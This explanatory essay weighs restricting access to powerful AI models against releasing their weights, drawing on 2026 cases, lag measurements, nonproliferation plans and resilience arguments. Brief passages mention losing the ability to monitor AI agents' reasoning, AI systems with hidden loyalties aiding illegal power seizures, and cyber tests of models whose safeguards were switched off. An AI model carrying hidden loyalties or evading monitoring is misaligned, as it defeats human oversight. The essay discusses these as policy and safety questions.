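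OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by the blogger thezvi.

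The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that managers told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, but that they gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would now be afraid to speak up. Twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

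Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a secrecy rule while doing useful safety work. The case does show that the secrecy a company needs to keep its models from criminals and spies also makes it harder for employees to tell outsiders about abuse. Restricting access also makes the public depend more on the few people who can see a model to report problems.

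### Is it easier to watch a few people than millions?

Supporters of restriction can admit that the companies controlling access are no more trustworthy than anyone else and still argue that these companies are easier to hold to account. A government can inspect five companies, and their customers, employees and rivals can take them to court, but nobody can do the same with millions of people running a model at home.

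Some evidence supports this reply. METR was able to investigate OpenAI's agents because they belonged to a known company with records to examine. If hundreds of anonymous users had downloaded the same agents, investigators might never have found out who was responsible. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts and won in one.

But accountability can be slow. The government designated Anthropic in March, the first judgment came in August, and the dispute was still in court in November. The company's customers faced uncertainty throughout.

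Outside checks can also depend on the people being checked. Anthropic has given METR "employee-like access", but Anthropic's staff can withhold some information, including the design of its models. METR said that OpenAI removed some of the findings METR could share from a similar trial, according to Hindustan Times.

Lawsuits can't undo a successful coup, because the new rulers would control the courts. Punishment is a poor deterrent for people who expect to escape it, so checks on the people who control access to AI have to stop the worst abuses before they happen.

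Another reply is that public institutions could control access, as an alternative to both open release and secret control. Parliament or Congress could set the rules, a regulator could apply them, and courts could review its decisions. The regulator would not need to possess the models, just as aviation authorities can ground aircraft without owning an airline. Howard himself supports some regulation. He wants rules for high-risk uses, liability for people who cause harm, and disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

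He worries, though, that the companies will capture any licensing board, and points out that many of the people behind the 2023 proposal had ties to OpenAI or Google. The Pentagon case raises a different worry, because the department that judged Anthropic a risk was also a customer that had failed to get the contract it wanted. An accountable regulator should not be controlled by either the companies or their biggest customer.

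### The surveillance that enforcement might need

The reply that a few controllers are easier to watch works only if watching them is enough to prevent the harm. If anyone could cause mass destruction with everyday materials, the authorities would have to watch everyone.

Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can call the police. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He thinks that if a few cities had already been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

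Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use such a system to protect themselves from rebellion, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try anything else. But he thinks waiting is also dangerous, because the system would take years to build and the warning before it was needed might be only days or hours. He therefore considers building it early and leaving most of it switched off. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely, if it replaced a more reckless one begun in a crisis. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

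In the earlier arithmetic, the Panopticon would greatly reduce the risk from individuals but could add far more than 0.9 points to the risk from controllers. Leaving it switched off protects people only as long as they can trust whoever has the power to turn it on.

Current restrictions on AI need much less surveillance. The developer of a closed model has to scan private conversations to check requests to its own service, but it doesn't have to put a camera in anyone's home. Howard argues that restrictions on building models would eventually require surveillance of personal computers, because people could link their machines to train a model together. But as long as training a dangerous model takes a large data centre, inspectors can watch a small number of buildings.

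The case for restriction is strongest when the authorities have to watch only a few places. If enforcement would mean monitoring every laptop, restriction might well do more harm than the misuse it is meant to prevent.

### Checks on both users and controllers

Someone who distrusts both the public and the controllers can look for rules that make abuse harder for each of them.

| Check | Effect on users | Effect on controllers | Main weakness |
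|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Everyone has to meet the same standard | Favouritism is easier to spot | Dishonest applicants know what to fake |
| Outside auditors | Someone tests whether vetting and filters work | Someone looks for hidden loyalties and secret uses | Companies may limit what auditors see or publish |
| Appeal | Honest people can correct a wrongful refusal | Controllers have to give reasons | Appeals take time, and dishonest people can appeal too |
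| Time limits | Access widens unless the danger continues | Controllers have to justify each renewal | A restriction could end too soon |
| Several independent holders | No single body can let a dangerous user in alone, if all must agree | No single body has exclusive control | Each copy of a model is another target for thieves |

Sharing control among several institutions can raise or lower the risk of abuse, depending on whether each can use the model alone. Suppose each of three institutions has an independent 2% chance a year of falling under the control of someone who would abuse a powerful model. If each can use the model alone, the chance that at least one falls under such control is about 6% a year, compared with 2% for a single holder. If all three must approve a dangerous use, the chance that all three fall in the same year is less than one in 100,000.

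That calculation assumes the three are independent. If one president appoints the heads of all three, the real figure could be close to 2%. This is why Madison did not want the branches of government to appoint or pay each other. Bostrom's proposal for surveillance, which he calls structured transparency, is similar. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed.

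Requiring every holder to agree lets any one of them block a useful decision, so it makes most sense for a few extremely dangerous uses. For ordinary work, it is better for several companies to have comparable models, so that none has exclusive access and customers can leave one that treats them badly.

Auditors need similar independence. A company should not be able to choose an auditor, pay it and then suppress its findings. The OpenAI dispute also suggests creating a secure channel through which employees can show confidential material to an auditor legally bound to protect it. Employees could then report a danger without deciding which secrets to leak, and a company that fired one of them would have to explain why to an auditor who had seen the evidence.

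An appeal should not always delay a restriction, since an emergency may leave no time for a hearing. A regulator could act first, give written reasons within days and let an independent judge review the decision soon after. Anthropic argues that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's complaint about due process, but a new law on access could state the procedure clearly enough to avoid a similar dispute.

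Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developers' own executives, and let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties. These safeguards would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused. Governments would then have to accept military systems that disobey some orders. The Washington ruling could discourage companies from building such systems, because it lets the Pentagon treat a supplier's restrictions as a security risk even when the supplier means well.

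## Can access be kept restricted, and for how long?

Even a fair and well-supervised restriction is useful only until the people it shuts out can get an equally capable model elsewhere. In recent years, they have usually been able to do so in less than a year.

### How a capability spreads

Capabilities spread partly because training gets cheaper. Chips improve and researchers learn to get the same performance from less computing, so a model that only the richest companies could afford to build one year is affordable for many others a few years later. The leading companies stay ahead because they use the same improvements to build better models.

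Distillation makes catching up even cheaper. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that distillation helped but thinks it was far from the whole explanation.

People can also steal or leak the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. But capabilities have mostly spread because a second developer built a comparable model and published it. Keeping a capability restricted therefore means preventing every developer that can build it from publishing it, since a single release would end the restriction.

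### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka took the model's score on a combined index of AI tests and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

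Other estimates of the overall gap are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The measured gap also depends on the test, because developers can train their models for well-known ones. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

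In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February. On the simulated attacks, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treats the simulated-attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test on.

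Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. In one simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed.

A model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks just over half as long as frontier models can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

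Most people also can't run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Models that fit on a single chip are much further behind the leading models. Someone acting alone can still rent computing power or use a company that hosts the model, and the hardware is hardly an obstacle for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

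### The plan to lock down chips and weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out an unusually complete plan for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's AI chief. They call for nonproliferation, a policy of keeping a dangerous capability from spreading beyond approved holders. Their plan has three parts:

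1. **Chip security.** Governments track advanced chips to stop them reaching the wrong people, partly through features built into the chips' own firmware.
2. **Protection of weights.** Developers guard the weights of dangerous models against spies, thieves and their own staff.
3. **Safeguards.** Technical measures make a model less likely to help its users carry out an attack.

The measures for restricting access depend on each other. Safeguards may stop someone who uses a closed model, but not someone who has the weights. Protecting the weights prevents theft, but doesn't stop a group from training its own model. Tracking chips is supposed to do that. Publishing the weights of any model dangerous enough to need all these measures would defeat the plan.

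Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't rely on these measures to restrain rival great powers. They have a separate proposal for that, based on deterrence.

### Why a fixed danger gets harder to contain

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that trying to contain dangerous AI models indefinitely would fail and would damage people's freedom. She still accepts most of the reasoning behind containment, agreeing that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society isn't ready.

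Whether her argument holds depends on what a government is trying to control. It can keep monitoring the most advanced models by watching the few largest data centres, because training the best model always takes enormous resources. Stopping anyone from getting AI with a particular ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, is much harder because AI with that ability gets cheaper every year.

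To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model with this ability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $4 million after five years and about $17,000 after ten. Inspectors who began with a handful of companies would have to watch thousands of businesses and universities, and eventually anyone who could afford a used car. Costs may not fall that steadily, but Toner thinks a high-end gaming chip can often do what required a world-class computing cluster only a couple of years earlier.

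One reply is that restricting only the most advanced models might be enough, because defenders will always have better models than terrorists. A newer model could find the software flaws that an older one would exploit, or help design a vaccine against a virus that an older one helped to make. Toner thinks this can work to some extent. But someone still has to install the patch or manufacture the vaccine.

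She does support keeping new frontier models private for a while, and suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. A delay that short would require far less intrusive controls than a permanent ban.

### An adaptation buffer with dates

Toner's alternative is to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming widely available. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They can gain more time by delaying wide release or forecasting the capability before it arrives.

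The models released in 2026 provide an example:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it to about 50 organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with filters |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index |

Counting from April, defenders had about seven months. They would have had none if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, without filters, as soon as it was ready. The buffer for hacking may be longer than that, because the index measures overall ability and Moonshot considers its model worse at hacking than the best closed models.

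Defenders used only part of that time well. Two days before Moonshot published the weights, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known fix.

The next buffer, the time before open-weight models catch up, has already begun. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical successful run with the newest model cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network, so the test doesn't show that these models could break into any well-run company. GPT-6 Astra was available by October. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one of them should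 match it by about February to May 2027.

Preparations in biology have been much slower. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. America's new DNA screening rules won't fully apply until late 2027, so this one measure, which has large gaps, will have taken more than two years.

Toner admits that her strategy could fail. The buffers may be too short, or several dangers may arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

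### Is AI more like uranium or encryption?

People who want to contain AI often point to nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have. Toner asks what would have happened if bombs had needed less uranium every year. Governments would first have watched enrichment plants, then smaller and smaller sites, and finally anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

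Kapoor and Narayanan write that containing nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They think containment was somewhat enforceable only because it is very hard to build a bomb without enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent requirement.

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium. Few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes a huge number, so the comparison works fairly well for frontier models. It fails once somebody publishes a model, because a model, unlike enriched uranium, is a file that anyone can copy, and the copies work as well as the original.

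Opponents of restriction prefer to compare AI with encryption, which keeps messages secret. In the 1990s, the American government restricted the export of encryption software, proposed giving the authorities a way into all encryption, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

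Model weights, like encryption software, are pure information, though a set of weights can take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than encryption code. A bigger difference is what happens if control fails. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the authorities feared being unable to read criminals' messages. With powerful AI, the fear is that one user could start a pandemic. The encryption dispute is therefore good evidence that governments struggle to contain useful software, but weak evidence that no great harm follows when they fail.

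### Resilience as an alternative

Kapoor and Narayanan call some government measures "extraordinary" and think these need a much stronger justification than ordinary ones. They look for three marks:

- The measure restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before any has occurred.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

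A measure can have any number of these marks. The export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 had all three. It responded to a reported weakness rather than an attack, cut off users who had done nothing wrong, and came in an unpublished letter. DNA screening has the first two, and Kapoor and Narayanan still recommend it. The more marks a measure has, the more justification it needs, but a measure that prevents a grave danger and imposes only a light burden may have enough.

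They also want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say how far those measures should go, including whether to ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or restrict where AI researchers can travel. They expect the demands to grow as models improve if no limit is stated.

Some critics of restricting access would put most of the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Such defences work whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a stolen one or no AI at all. Restricting access depends on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat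 it, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defences in the meantime.

An obvious objection to relying on resilience is that governments aren't building it. Kapoor and Narayanan largely concede this, and call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience requires Congress to provide money and many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together, which the American government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because the president's officials can do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

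Resilience takes time to build, which is a serious problem for anyone who offers it as a complete substitute for restriction. If a dangerous model arrives next spring and hospitals will not be ready for three years, their planned defences won't protect patients in the meantime. Restricting access to the model would protect them for only a few months, though, if someone publishes a similar one in the autumn.

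### What developers can do before release

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so a developer that plans to publish the weights has to do most of its safety work beforehand. It can test the model for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test it, warn the people who would have to defend against it, and offer it only through its own service for a while. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights by 4 November, so it had less than two weeks after launch when it could still have withdrawn the model.

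Moonshot also tried removing dangerous material from the training data. As training continued, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage of training. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming material.

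*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot also tested a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, so an attacker who wanted the missing ability could have used that model instead.

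Moonshot still helped by publishing the comparison, which few developers do. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same figures. Anyone can test the released model now that its weights are public, but only Moonshot can test the unfiltered version.

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot aimed not to push the limits of what AI can do in hacking with its open weights, and it argues that open models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. But a standard of not pushing the limits loosens as the most capable models improve. If closed models become able to shut down a power grid, a developer could publish a model that can do the same a few months later and still meet the standard.

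Filtering seems to work better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch after removing texts related to biological threats. The models knew far less about the subject but did as well as others on unrelated tasks. They were also more than ten times as resistant to deliberate retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection. However, they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

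The difference is probably because dangerous facts about viruses appear in a fairly small set of texts, while hacking uses the same skills as ordinary programming. But the results may not apply to the largest models. The models in the biology experiment had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3. A more capable model might work out some of what its developer had removed.

### Would a ban only hide the danger?

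Some opponents of restriction argue that banning open-weight models would move the risk somewhere less visible. People who wanted an unrestricted model would turn to leaked copies, private exchanges or developers in countries without the ban. Researchers couldn't easily study those models, whereas thousands of people can test a public model within days. Defenders might therefore first learn what the models can do from an attack.

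Publishing a model's weights lets everyone examine what it can do, but nobody can then monitor how people use it. If the weights stay closed, outsiders know less about the model, but the developer can see what its users ask for, which is how Anthropic discovered the five biology cases it reported in September.

Hidden copies would also reach fewer people. A secret market might supply a well-connected criminal gang, but probably not most of the disturbed loners who worry Amodei. But a ban in one country wouldn't keep the models secret if developers elsewhere kept publishing them. A developer can also give outside researchers access to a closed model, which allows much of the scrutiny that publishing it would, without giving everyone a copy.

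### What a few months are worth

A delay reduces risk while it lasts, but most of its value comes from what people do with the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an unrestricted model would create a 1% chance of catastrophe every year. Over ten years, the total chance is about 9.6%. Holding the model back for four months and doing nothing else lowers the total to about 9.3%. If defenders use those four months to halve the yearly risk from then on, the total falls to about 4.7%.

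In four months, a well-staffed open-source software project could go through several rounds of finding and fixing flaws, but the updates also have to reach users within that time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. A delay therefore helps large companies that patch quickly the most. A hospital that updates its machines once a year might not benefit unless somebody pays for help.

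If the model could help a novice cause a pandemic, a month of delay prevents more expected harm in biology than in software, because the worst case is so much larger. But four months is too short for most of the work that would make the model safe to release. In that time, a government could order more masks and perhaps begin testing aircraft wastewater at more airports, but building vaccine factories and closing the gaps in DNA screening would take years. Delaying release for years would require every developer near the frontier, in China as well as in America, to hold back models with the same ability.
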